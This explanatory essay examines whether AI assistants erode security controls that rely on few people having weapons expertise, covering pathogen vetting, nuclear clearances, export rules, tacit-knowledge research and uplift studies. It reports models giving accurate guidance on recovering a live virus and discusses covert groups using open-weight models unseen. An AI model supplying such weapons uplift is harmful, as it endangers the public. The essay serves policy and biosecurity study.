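# Do AI assistants weaken security controls that depend on how few people have dangerous expertise?

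## Controls on people and the know-how they guard

Governments limit the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons partly by controlling things, such as enriched uranium, pathogen samples and specialised equipment, and partly by controlling people. A personnel-based control is a security measure, such as a security clearance or a visa refusal, that acts on people who hold dangerous expertise or could gain it.

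Some of these measures work only if few people have dangerous expertise. If only a few thousand people know how to do a dangerous thing, a government can hope to identify them, check them, keep them in honest work and limit whom they teach. AI assistants answer technical questions at any hour for almost anyone, and many can now also work from photographs and video. If an assistant can stand in for an experienced colleague, the number of human experts matters less, and measures that depend on that number may become less effective. Specialists disagree about how far this has happened.

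The answer probably differs between controls because they guard different things. A check on a person may protect scarce skill, meaning the ability to do the work, or secret information, such as a classified design. It may also protect access to materials and places, such as a vial, a quantity of plutonium, or the room that holds either. Most controls do a little of each, but one purpose usually dominates, and the control's name does not always indicate which.

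### Materials, places and secrets

The American rules on dangerous pathogens screen people to control access to materials. The US health and agriculture departments jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates who may possess, use or transfer listed pathogens and toxins, including the organisms that cause anthrax and smallpox. Anyone who wants access must first pass a security risk assessment, an electronic records check by a unit of the FBI. At the end of 2024 the programme had 8,902 approved people and 230 registered organisations. During the year it granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and barred 18 people, seven of them because they were in the country unlawfully.

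*Security Risk Assessments*, official guidance to laboratories archived in 2012, counts people as having access if they hold a listed agent or could get hold of one, however much or little they know. An institution that only stores samples must therefore obtain approval for everyone who can open the freezers, while a gifted virologist who works only with unlisted organisms needs none. A general rise in biological competence would not defeat this check, because the check does not limit competence, but it would make a failure more dangerous, since more people could use a stolen sample.

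Clearances for nuclear weapons work protect mainly secrets and, to a lesser extent, materials. The US Department of Energy, which owns the country's weapons laboratories and production plants, issues a clearance called Q for nuclear weapons information. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency within the department that maintains the warheads, accounted for 65% of Q clearances, according to its archived 2009 page *Personnel Security Program*. The best source on the current scale is GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023), an audit by the US Congress's spending watchdog. It reports that the department had over 13,000 employees and more than 120,000 contractor workers in 2022. Officials said only that "a significant percentage" held special nuclear clearances.

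According to Sandia National Laboratories' *DOE Clearance Topics of Interest*, the Department of Energy may terminate a clearance once the holder no longer needs access to classified matter or to special nuclear material (plutonium and certain forms of uranium). The holder then signs a statement, because the duty to protect the information continues long afterwards. The employer can withdraw access to the site, but the person keeps the skills gained over years of practice, and the statement covers only what they may disclose.

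Many cleared staff also come under the Human Reliability Program (HRP), the Department of Energy's system for monitoring people after it has hired them. The regulation in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal rules, covers posts with access to certain materials, nuclear explosive devices and facilities. Staff need certification before they start these duties and again at least every twelve months. Some posts also require a counterintelligence evaluation, which can include a polygraph. According to the department's *What Is the HRP?*, the training teaches people to notice odd behaviour, report security concerns and disclose prescription drugs.

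The department does not rely only on these checks of whether a person can be trusted near a weapon. GAO also describes sensors, inspections, armed guards and a rule that people responsible for sensitive items must keep each other, or the items, in plain view. But more than eight years after the department set up a separate Insider Threat Program to coordinate these measures, it had still not put seven of the required elements in place.

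### Skill

The UK's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) comes closest to a pure control on skill. International students and researchers of certain nationalities need its approval before they can work at a British university on subjects that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction or advanced conventional arms. In a debate in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 13th January 2026* (2026), Seema Malhotra, a Foreign Office minister, told MPs that the scheme exists to stop the transfer of sensitive "skills, knowledge, networks, relationships and technological capability", and that sensitive knowledge "cannot be recovered" once it is shared.

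Applications rose from about 17,000 in 2017 to about 35,000 in 2025. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2025) gives 33,945 applications from 1 January to 13 November 2025, of which 670 took longer than the standard 30 working days. Wendy Chamberlain, the MP who called the debate, spoke of waits of up to six months and of researchers who gave up and went to other countries. These figures measure workload and inconvenience, but probably nobody knows how many weapons programmes went short of a trained engineer because of the scheme.

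American export law has a similar aim. If an engineer in the United States explains controlled technology to a foreign colleague, the law treats the conversation as an export to the colleague's home country, known as a "deemed export". BIS's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*, guidance from the Commerce Department bureau that issues the licences, exempts US citizens, permanent residents and people with certain protected statuses. Technology can be released by sight, by speech or through a person's own experience. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* includes the use abroad of personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States, and it justifies the rule by pointing to how effectively laboratory work passes on know-how. Separate rules for military technology cover instruction explicitly, and teaching or training a foreign national can be a "defense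 service" and therefore an export, according to Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies*.

The number of licences sought for deemed exports is harder to establish. BIS processed 1,016 such cases in fiscal 2002, according to its *Bureau of Industry and Security Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2002*. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 gives about 30,500 licence applications of every kind in the calendar year, which is only an upper limit on the number for deemed exports. Most academic science never enters the system, because the law broadly excludes fundamental research, roughly the basic and applied work that scientists ordinarily publish. According to Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports*, most university research involves no deemed exports, but the situations staff should watch for include training that would reveal controlled technology.

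The deemed-export rule protects unpublished technical information, often a company's own, and the skills people pick up by working together. It deliberately excludes published science, which is also what a language model can most easily have learned.

Another type of control tries to reduce experts' motive to sell their knowledge. After the Soviet Union broke up, the International Science and Technology Center gave former weapons scientists grants for civilian research, to give them less reason to offer their services to hostile governments. A committee of the US National Academies judged the center's first two years a success but still rated the proliferation risk as high.

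### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Student vetting, limits on teaching and grants for weapons scientists are all based on the assumption that dangerous expertise spreads mainly through the people who have it. If people could learn it just as well from documents, refusing a student a place would achieve little, because anyone can use a library.

The usual defence of the assumption distinguishes explicit knowledge from tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be written down by one person and followed by another, as with a formula or a set of assembly instructions. Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down, so people usually learn it through practice or from someone experienced. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi named the idea, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, a cyclist can stay upright without being able to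 state the rule for balancing, and a beginner who memorised the rule would still fall off.

The sociologist Harry Collins made the idea something researchers could study in the field. In work published in 1974, he followed laboratories trying to build a new type of laser that other groups had already described in print. He found no one who had managed it from written sources alone. Every successful group had been in personal contact with people who already had a working laser of that type.

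Writers on weapons now commonly divide tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what makes it hard to pass on. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 article by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak for the biosecurity group SecureBio, defines them. Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that somebody could put into words, or already has, but that in practice stays unspoken or hard to find, such as which step of a published method tends to fail and what the failure looks like. Somatic tacit knowledge is muscle memory and a physical feel for the work. Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group whose members have learned to coordinate what each of them knows.

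Researchers disagree about the last category, communal practices. Jia and her co-authors allow that these may, in principle, break down into the weak and somatic kinds. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, rejects this sort of reduction. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she argues that a team creates knowledge that exceeds the sum of what its members know and that no single member fully possesses, and that this knowledge tends to vanish when the team splits up. She argues that knowledge also lies in the organisation itself, in its habits of reasoning and the way it divides up work. Even what an individual knows is partly unconscious, on her account, and passes to another person only through long side-by-side work, often without either of them noticing.

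The dispute has practical consequences. If a team's knowledge consists only of things its members could have written down, a good enough assistant might in time reconstruct most of it. But if Ouagrham-Gormley is right, no amount of text will be enough to reconstruct it.

Jia and colleagues also propose sorting skills by how long they take to learn. They estimate that a beginner can pick up simple manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without. Adapting a method to new conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years. These estimates are judgements from experienced laboratory scientists rather than measurements. Still, they distinguish between kinds of tacit knowledge that this debate tends to treat as equally hard to acquire. A somatic skill such as typing can be quick to learn, and a skill that is hard to learn may be unnecessary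 for the task in question.

### What an assistant could supply

Weak tacit knowledge is the kind an AI assistant can most plausibly provide. Much of it is already written down in theses, manuals and old forum threads, and a model that has learned from these sources can produce the relevant remark when a user describes a problem. A search engine can find the same remark only if the user knows what to look for. If nobody has written the point down, the model has to infer it and may get it wrong.

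An assistant can at best coach a user who is trying to acquire somatic knowledge. It can describe a movement and suggest corrections from a photograph or video of the user's attempt, which may shorten the practice needed, but the user must still practise. Automation, by contrast, removes the need for a manual skill without teaching it to anyone. Lalitha Sundaram, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, thinks a list of instructions from a chatbot is unlikely to be enough for a usable biological weapon, and calls the move from the screen to the physical world a significant pinch point. But she also asks whether more interactive teaching, together with the standardisation and automation of laboratory work, might weaken this barrier.

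Communal knowledge looks like the hardest kind for an AI assistant to supply. A model can answer questions from several specialisms, so it may spare a small group the search for a missing specialist. But that would not by itself give the group the shared routines of people who have worked together for years.

Ouagrham-Gormley's objection applies to all three kinds. Whatever an assistant tells its user is explicit knowledge again once it appears on the screen. The user must still fit it to local equipment, supplies and conditions, and a person without a grounding in the field cannot tell good advice from bad. This seems right about a single answer. It is less obviously right about a long exchange in which the user reports what happened and the model revises its advice, since that begins to resemble the way people learn from a colleague working beside them. Experiments are needed to show how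 close the resemblance is in practice.

### Uplift

Such experiments measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources, such as the internet. The choice of comparison group matters because even a public library would improve people's results compared with no help at all.

In an invented example, 10 of 100 people succeed at a task using internet search, and 15 of another 100 succeed using both search and a model. The difference is five percentage points. The risk ratio, the second group's success rate divided by the first's, is 1.5, where 1 would mean no difference. A rise from 2% to 3% or from 40% to 60% would give the same ratio, though a security official would hardly treat those two rises alike.

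It also matters whose performance improves. In this field, a novice is a person with little or no hands-on training in the subject. A trained user is a working scientist, engineer or programmer who uses a model in their own area of work. Public debate has mostly concerned novices, and Jia and colleagues suggest this is because missing know-how is a beginner's most obvious obstacle. But novices, who have the most to learn, may also be the least able to use what a model tells them. Trained users can spot bad answers more often and have the equipment and habits to test good ones, though Ouagrham-Gormley points out that they still have to do the testing. Results for one group therefore may not apply to the other.

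Uplift of novices would add people to the pool that student vetting and limits on teaching are meant to keep small, whereas uplift of trained users would leave the pool the same size but change what its members can do. For instance, an AI assistant could help them with the parts of a project just outside their specialty, where they would once have needed a colleague. They may get this help without a visa application or export licence, which is one reason some AI developers have begun to run trusted-user programmes that reserve certain model abilities for people they have checked.

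Most trained people have also never been through the kind of vetting that pathogen laboratories require. American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2022 alone, according to official statistics that Jia and colleagues cite, while the select agent programme had fewer than 9,000 approved people in 2024. Many of those graduates have only basic bench skills, and few will ever handle a listed pathogen, but they are well past the novice stage.

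## The case that AI models weaken these controls

Watching a few thousand experts protects a country only if nearly everyone else cannot do comparable harm. People who say AI weakens personnel-based controls think this condition is starting to fail. They argue mostly from biology, where the necessary materials are far easier to get than plutonium.

The best-known version of the argument comes from Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI published on 26 January 2026. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, so his warning covers his own company's products. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which drew on an advance copy, listed terrorism among his main worries, along with job losses and authoritarian governments.

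Policy institutes have taken similar positions. Harvard's Belfer Center says language models can substitute for tacit knowledge that people used to acquire over decades. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes AI as speeding up a nearly century-long decline in the expertise needed for biological weapons. Sceptics find this trend less alarming. Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, notes that people have issued the same warning about each new biological technology since the 1980s.

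### Ability and motive

Killing a great many people takes both ability and desire, and Amodei argues that few people have had both. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and "a lot to lose". Such people seldom want to murder strangers. A "disturbed loner" may well want to, and can carry out a school shooting, but probably can't release a plague.

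Amodei acknowledges exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind the American anthrax attacks of 2001. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. But none of them used a contagious agent in these attacks, and Amodei argues that this is because even they lacked the ability.

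He fears that a sufficiently capable model could turn anybody into "a PhD virologist who can be walked through the process". He has in mind something more like technical support than a document, with the model helping over weeks or months whenever a step goes wrong. This would "break the correlation between ability and motive", because the loner would gain the virologist's skill without their reasons for restraint.

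Amodei mostly proposes safeguards on the models themselves, but his argument also applies to visas and clearances. If he is right, the years of study it takes to become a virologist have also served as unofficial vetting, removing most impulsive or unstable people before any government screens them. Doctoral students who apply under the UK scheme have already come through that vetting, while a person who gets the same ability from a chatbot has gone through neither the years of study nor the government's check.

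Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to count against the claim that people with the skill to carry out an attack are less likely to want to. Amodei raises this objection himself and answers that if an attack demands great skill, nearly everyone who succeeds at it will be skilled, even if skilled people are unusually unlikely to try. His logic is sound, but it also means that a list of successful attackers can't be used to test whether skilled people are less likely to try, since the list would look much the same either way.

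The number of trained biologists gives sceptics a better argument. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences each year. Yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University, told the outlet that having the skills does not necessarily make someone want to use such a weapon. This suggests that motive is scarce and that more skill need not mean more attacks. But Amodei's theory predicts the same pattern, because those biologists all went through the long training. Evidence about people who gained the skills through a shorter route would be more useful, but there is hardly any. Batalis puts the number of biological attacks in all of history at under a couple of dozen, which is too few to show whether a lack of knowledge stopped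 anyone else.

The objection Amodei rates highest is that dangerous people may not use AI's help. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim, might take months of patient work, and does not fit the military fantasies of many violent people. In a footnote, he observes that serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and that mass shootings became more common afterwards, with no change in technology to explain the shift. Killers seem to copy one another. If so, they may avoid biological weapons for decades after such weapons become feasible, or they may turn to them quickly after one notorious attack.

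Amodei considers this "very flimsy protection". Motives change, a rare motive "only has to materialize once", and ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers invest a great deal of time and effort. The argument began with people who lack discipline, so the example of the disciplined hijackers changes it somewhat. A patient group can also recruit or train a specialist, so it has less to gain from a chatbot than a loner does. Aum Shinrikyo had a member trained in virology, Seiichi Endo (whom Amodei wrongly calls its leader), but its biological work still failed. Amodei does not expect an attack as soon as one becomes widely possible, and says he would bet against it. He claims that the risk becomes serious when added up over millions of people and several years.

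By mid-2025, according to Amodei, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. In January 2026, he thought that models without safeguards were probably approaching the point where they could guide someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not biology, through the whole process. Models have improved a good deal since then. However, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the company's main trials that year as scoring people's written plans rather than anything they did in a lab.

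### Know-how in words

An assistant that guides a beginner through a long process has to pass on experience in words, and many specialists doubt that it can. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a 2025 paper by Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey for the American research institute RAND, argues that these doubts have made safety assessments too relaxed. Assessors assume that a would-be weapon maker needs tacit knowledge. If that is wrong, a model can be dangerous even though it only produces text.

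Their argument depends partly on how they define tacit knowledge. Stephen Turner's *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a detailed account of the paper, explains that they count knowledge as tacit if people cannot easily articulate it, so it stops being tacit once somebody has expressed it. They then divide what others call tacit knowledge into separate capabilities and ask whether a model could articulate guidance for each. The resulting list of "elements of success" covers obtaining materials as well as carrying out procedures.

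Ouagrham-Gormley objects that this kind of definition makes the conclusion too easy, because if tacit knowledge just means tips that nobody has written down yet, a machine can write them down. But the people who build the tests have some reason to think the category of tacit knowledge was too broad. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, told Transformer that his team was surprised when a model beat most expert virologists on troubleshooting questions meant to probe hands-on knowledge. He now suspects that people call such knowledge tacit because they need years of experience to connect so many scattered pieces of information and hold them in mind, while a model can hold them without that experience.

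Brent and McKelvey's main human example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb for his attacks in 2011. He had no real scientific training and learned mostly from online material. His notes, partly a work diary and partly a manual for sympathisers, show that besides following written instructions, he had to choose between alternatives, cope with practical limits and repeatedly work out why something had gone wrong. He did all this without a teacher.

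For personnel-based controls, his lack of a teacher matters more than the argument about definitions. He may have managed with explicit knowledge alone or built up tacit knowledge by practising, but either way he did not need an expert beside him. Student vetting and limits on teaching restrict access to experts.

It is less clear how much Breivik's case resembles the weapons work that these controls exist to prevent. Turner reports that Brent and McKelvey assert that what Breivik did was easily more complex than the laboratory manipulations involved in work with animal viruses. Even if that is true, it may be the wrong comparison, because living material can die or become contaminated at any stage. Ouagrham-Gormley also stresses that an agent in a laboratory is not yet a weapon, because the later stages of development require different skills. A single success is also weak evidence of the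 odds, since nobody knows how many people with similar aims and the same web pages gave up, failed or got caught.

Breivik's case is evidence that a determined person could build a bomb without experts in 2011, but not quite evidence that AI has made experts less necessary. It fits only part of Amodei's argument. It weakens the hope that violent people lack the patience for a long technical project, but it also shows that one man had both the motive and the ability without help from AI.

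Brent and McKelvey base their case about AI itself on dialogues with three models from 2024 (ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B). They judged that all three gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus, which they treat as a stand-in for work with other viruses. Llama is an open-weight model, so people can download it and run it without the developer's supervision, and nobody can now withdraw whatever help it gives. The paper calls for better tests of models, but the abstract of its first version, from June 2025, conceded that the window for these to make a difference "may have already closed".

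Accurate answers to two researchers, who presumably knew what to ask, are weaker evidence than a beginner's success would be. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report that models from mid-2025 often gave incorrect advice to novices in a laboratory trial, though models from 2026 did better. This finding gives some support to both sides. The novices were not getting the help that Brent and McKelvey describe, but if bad advice was part of the reason they struggled, their results are weaker evidence of how strong a barrier tacit knowledge is.

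Even with good advice from a model, users must still do the manual work themselves, but automation might do it for them. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments. The user needs less practical skill than before. However, people built the laboratory, kept it stocked and dealt with some equipment failures, and its demonstrations did not involve living cells. For now, such a system shifts much of the need for expertise from the user to the staff, whom a government could still vet.

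### Common skills and rare judgement

In an article subtitled "Lab Inexperience Is Not a Security Strategy", Jia and colleagues at SecureBio accept that expert judgement takes years to acquire. They argue that an attacker may not need it, because the simplest way to misuse biology requires only basic laboratory skills.

By one estimate, learning to run a laboratory procedure in the right order and on time takes weeks to months, and learning to recognise its common failures takes about as long. Hundreds of thousands of people do laboratory work in their jobs or courses. About 7,500 students a year, including some still at school, enter iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems. Amateurs use community laboratories, and a few teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. Training material is plentiful, and many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error.

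Anthropic found something similar in a small pilot in 2024. All eight participants did surprisingly well on basic procedures, including those who had only the internet, and Anthropic found no sign that the AI model helped.

The claim that basic skill is common is easier to accept than the claim that it is enough. Nobody can settle the second claim in public, since a convincing demonstration would itself be dangerous. iGEM teams also tend to have advisers, proper equipment and colleagues to ask, while someone working in secret lacks most of these. Even simple procedures need adapting to local conditions, and SecureBio itself estimates that learning to do this takes much longer than learning the procedures. Jia and her co-authors could reply that an attacker needs only one crude success, whereas a professional needs results that other people can repeat. This seems plausible for some kinds of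 harm, but much less so for a weapon that works as intended on a large scale.

The argument is also hard to use against AI in particular. If basic skill is sufficient, and hundreds of thousands of people already have it, then a shortage of experts was not protecting anybody before chatbots arrived. Something else must explain why attacks are rare. It could be a lack of motive, as Batalis suggests, or a lack of access to materials. Or people with ordinary skills may not know what to do with them. This last explanation should worry a government most, because an AI model could supply the missing direction without teaching any manual skill.

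### How much coverage a control could lose

Suppose that 10,000 people in a country could carry out some dangerous piece of work, and that the government has vetted 9,000 of them, or 90%. If AI models make another 90,000 people capable of the work, the government will have vetted only 9% of the people who can do it. The number of unvetted people with the capability rises from 1,000 to 91,000, even though the vetting works as well as it did before.

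That calculation assumes that a beginner with a chatbot is as likely to succeed as an experienced specialist. If each newcomer instead has 1% of an expert's chance of success, the 90,000 newcomers add as much danger as 900 experts. Together with the 1,000 unvetted experts already present, they are equivalent to 1,900 experts. The danger from unvetted people has then nearly doubled, which is serious but much less than the 91-fold increase in that calculation.

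The table repeats the calculation for other percentages. Its last column weights each person by their chance of success, so it gives vetted people's share of total ability rather than their share of the headcount.

| A newcomer's chance of success, relative to an expert's | Unvetted people, counted as experts | Vetted share of total ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 1,090 | 89% |
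| 1% | 1,900 | 83% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 47% |
| 100% | 91,000 | 9% |

Most of the dispute is over the percentage in the first column. Amodei expects models that amount to a PhD virologist in every pocket, which implies a figure close to 100%. Ouagrham-Gormley would presumably put it near zero for a working weapon. As the percentage rises from 0.1% to 10%, the control goes from barely affected to covering less than half of the relevant ability. Nobody can measure a percentage that small directly, because telling a chance of one in a thousand from one in a hundred would take a very large experiment.

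Motive also changes the total. Suppose that newcomers are ten times as likely as experts to want to do harm. Each newcomer with 1% of an expert's ability then adds 10% as much risk as an expert, rather than 1%, and the unvetted are equivalent to 10,000 experts instead of 1,900. Amodei's claim about loners is therefore very important to the case, because if he is right about who gains ability, even a small gain can do a lot of damage.

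An average of 1% might mean that all 90,000 newcomers have a slim chance, or that 900 of them are as good as experts and the rest have no chance. Breivik's example suggests that persistence varies enormously, so the second possibility is at least as realistic. It would also be harder for a vetting office to deal with, because those 900 people would have no degree, employer or visa application to bring them to its attention.

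Finally, the experts have AI models too. If a model doubles every expert's chance of success, the 1,000 unvetted experts become equivalent to 2,000, a larger increase than the 90,000 newcomers add at 1%. Brent and McKelvey complain that existing tests don't measure help to people who already have skills, and most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices. Coverage would not reflect this danger, because doubling the experts' chances while the newcomers' stay the same raises the vetted share of total ability from 83% to 86%, even though the unvetted become more dangerous.

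## The case that the controls still hold

People who think personnel-based controls still work dispute the most important figure in that calculation, a newcomer's chance of success. They put it close to zero because they believe most of a weapons programme's knowledge lies in its staff and how they work together. They add that clearances and laboratory checks also protect secrets, materials and buildings, which an AI assistant's advice does not supply.

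### Skill that fades without practice

The classic study concerns nuclear weapons, where there really are few experts. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that if design work stopped and nobody trained new designers, nuclear weapons would in an important though qualified sense be uninvented. The documents would survive, but a country that wanted the weapons back would have to redo much of the original work.

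MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) reprints evidence that came partly from interviews with nuclear weapons designers at the two American design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore. One designer estimated that the country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and another estimated about seventy. A physicist needed some five years on the job to become useful and perhaps ten to learn it fully. The designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but these left out parts of the physics, so someone had to judge when to trust them. Designers learned that judgement from older colleagues and from test explosions. One tried to write it all down in a classified textbook and gave up.

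The interviewees had reasons to stress that their skills fade without practice. Most people in the laboratories opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and the need for practice is a good argument for more testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge the problem, and reply that the minority who favoured a ban didn't deny the role of judgement either. A more serious limit is that these designers worked on highly refined weapons, in which small errors matter much more than they do in cruder ones.

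Past attempts to copy a bomb support the argument more firmly. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war. When the United States ended the collaboration, these scientists helped write a manual from memory, and Britain set out to duplicate the design used at Nagasaki. The work took five years, longer than the original project, and the team had to change the design along the way. The delay was partly because resources were tight and other British organisations would not release skilled staff.

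However, every country with a well-documented programme seems to have succeeded with its first nuclear test, including some that had nobody with experience of an earlier programme. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that this counts against a strong version of their view. Nearly every programme also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, so nobody can say how long the design work alone would have taken. The record supports the claim that a state without the know-how needs years of work and a large staff, but it doesn't show that missing know-how stops a state willing to commit those resources.

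Iraq's programme before the 1991 Gulf War may be the closest precedent for the question about AI, because Iraq tried to make up for its lack of expertise by collecting the open literature, obtaining weapons-relevant computer programs and buying advanced machines from Western companies. After some fifteen years it still had no bomb, and a lack of skilled people was a main reason. Another reason was that Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, which forced the programme onto a harder route to its material. But an AI model can also answer questions from an engineer who is stuck, which Iraq's books and machines could not do.

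### Instructions in a new place

Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, who studies weapons expertise at Arizona State University, have made a similar argument about biology. They argue that written instructions depend on the conditions where their author worked, down to the acidity of the local water, so even experts have to adapt them. Ouagrham-Gormley's main examples in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* are two Soviet weapons that factories could not make, even with full instructions, until the designers came to help.

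Vogel found the same difficulty in ordinary science. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley recounts Vogel's study of a New York laboratory that had synthesised a virus. A Belgian researcher went there to learn a single preparatory step that looks simple and is taught to students in class. He took about a year to learn it, then couldn't do it when he returned to Belgium. The scientists thought the water might be the cause.

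The researcher had spent a year beside some of the best teachers available, and a chatbot is unlikely to have explained the step better than they did. But an AI model would have been available once he was home and no longer had them with him. It could have suggested things to check, including the water, and kept track of what he had already tried, though it would have depended on what he could observe and report. A model can probably shorten the search for a fault that leaves a visible trace, but do little about one that nobody notices or measures.

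Ouagrham-Gormley also thinks that scientists persist through repeated failure mainly when they have seen someone else succeed. Reading in a model's output that others have managed a task is weaker encouragement than watching them do it, particularly if a few of the model's earlier answers were wrong.

Some people on this side accept that technology can erode tacit knowledge. Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, argued years before chatbots that information technology had helped erode some aspects of it. They still concluded that analysts who neglect tacit knowledge get a distorted picture of the threat. *Bioweapons proliferation*, an article Vogel wrote after the September 11 attacks, found the existing concepts of tacit knowledge too crude for assessing the threat or designing policy. If they are right, analysts should ask which parts of the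 know-how a new technology erodes, and at which stages of the work.

Ouagrham-Gormley complains that most assessments look only at the first stage, the design of an agent. In a hypothetical project with ten stages, a group with a 50% chance of completing each one would complete all ten about once in a thousand attempts. A model that made one stage certain would only double that chance, which is a strong reason to distrust a test that covers a single stage. But a model that raised the chance at every stage to 70% would raise the overall chance to almost 3%, nearly thirty times what it was. Having many stages therefore protects well against a model that helps with only a few of them, but less well against one that helps with most.

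### Teams and secrecy

A weapons programme also has to be managed, and many have been managed badly. Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, attributes success or failure largely to management, work organisation and the social environment. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), reviewing her 2014 book of the same name in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, note that rigid planning and secrecy led some Soviet staff to fake results. They also cite research on the Iraqi and Libyan nuclear programmes, in which scientists who feared their dictators gave unrealistic accounts of their progress. An AI model would not have helped much there, because it would have worked from the same false reports.

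Poor management does not always stop a weapons program, though. Eden and colleagues also note that the Soviet Union produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria despite its inefficiencies. A small group without a state's money and time could presumably recover from far fewer mistakes.

Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that a team's shared knowledge disappears when its members separate. This is a problem for one personnel-based control, the grants to former Soviet weapons scientists, which mostly kept people at their old institutes. She told Hear This Idea that this worked well where the important knowledge belonged to individuals. Where it belonged to teams, the grants kept the teams together, often on projects close to their old work, and so preserved the expertise that would be most dangerous if a government revived the programme.

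An AI model could keep records of what a team tried and explain them to newcomers, which might soften the loss when someone leaves. But it would lack the habits that nobody thought to record, and MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews suggest how easily people overlook this. One veteran said that during a pause in American nuclear testing that began in 1958, staff came to trust their calculations more, especially the younger staff once their older colleagues had left. A group that relied on a model in place of experienced colleagues could make the same mistake.

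In Ouagrham-Gormley's view, secrecy also conflicts directly with a programme's need to learn. A covert programme splits its staff into compartments and restricts who may talk to whom, so people who need each other's knowledge cannot get it. It also can't freely hire consultants or ask for help at conferences.

An AI model could probably help a covert group most with secrecy. The group could ask it technical questions without revealing the project to another person, and if the group used an open-weight model, even the developer would not see the questions. The model would still lack what a neighbouring compartment had discovered unless somebody entered it, and a model containing everything would give an informer or an inspector a single place to look. Even so, the argument from secrecy assumes that expert advice has to come from people, who might reveal the project. That assumption now looks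 weaker than the claims about hands-on skill and local conditions.

### Secrets, materials and premises

The other half of the case is that weapons take more than knowledge. A chatbot cannot give anyone a key to a freezer or any plutonium. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, lists some of what a state needs for a nuclear weapon: physicists and chemists, but also enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money, a test site and institutions able to manage a huge construction project.

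Clearances also protect information that a model's developer should not have. Gibson (2026), in the Los Alamos publication *Transforming learning*, explains that the specifics of how nuclear weapons work can be taught only in a secure environment, and that the laboratory may share much of this only with cleared staff. Public training data presumably contains none of it. This protection has never been complete. As early as 1946, according to a report that MacKenzie and Spinardi cite, a high-school physics teacher worked out the size of an atomic bomb from a document the government had released. A model that reasons well might make more such inferences, but they would remain guesses until someone could test them.

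The argument from materials is much stronger for nuclear weapons than for biological ones. Ouagrham-Gormley told the podcast that a nuclear programme needs both materials and knowledge that are hard to get, whereas a biological programme mainly lacks the knowledge, because ordinary science and industry use the same equipment and organisms. *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, also rates the skill to handle pathogens as a greater barrier than obtaining them. If AI models eroded nuclear know-how, the controls on plutonium and enriched uranium would still be in place, but the loss of biological know-how as a barrier would leave much less protection, apart from the checks on the most closely guarded pathogens.

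Even where controls on material are strong, better advice can make a failure more dangerous. Suppose ten people with partial skill obtain dangerous material over some period, and each has a 2% chance of turning it into a weapon. If an AI adviser raises that chance to 6%, the expected number of weapons triples, even though the guards and background checks work as well as before. To reduce the danger to its old level, the authorities would have to stop about seven of those ten thefts or purchases.

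An AI assistant probably makes the most difference to someone who knows all but one of the relevant fields, and who could have almost no chance alone but a real chance with help. This might be an insider who has already passed a laboratory's checks, or a small group that has bought stolen material.

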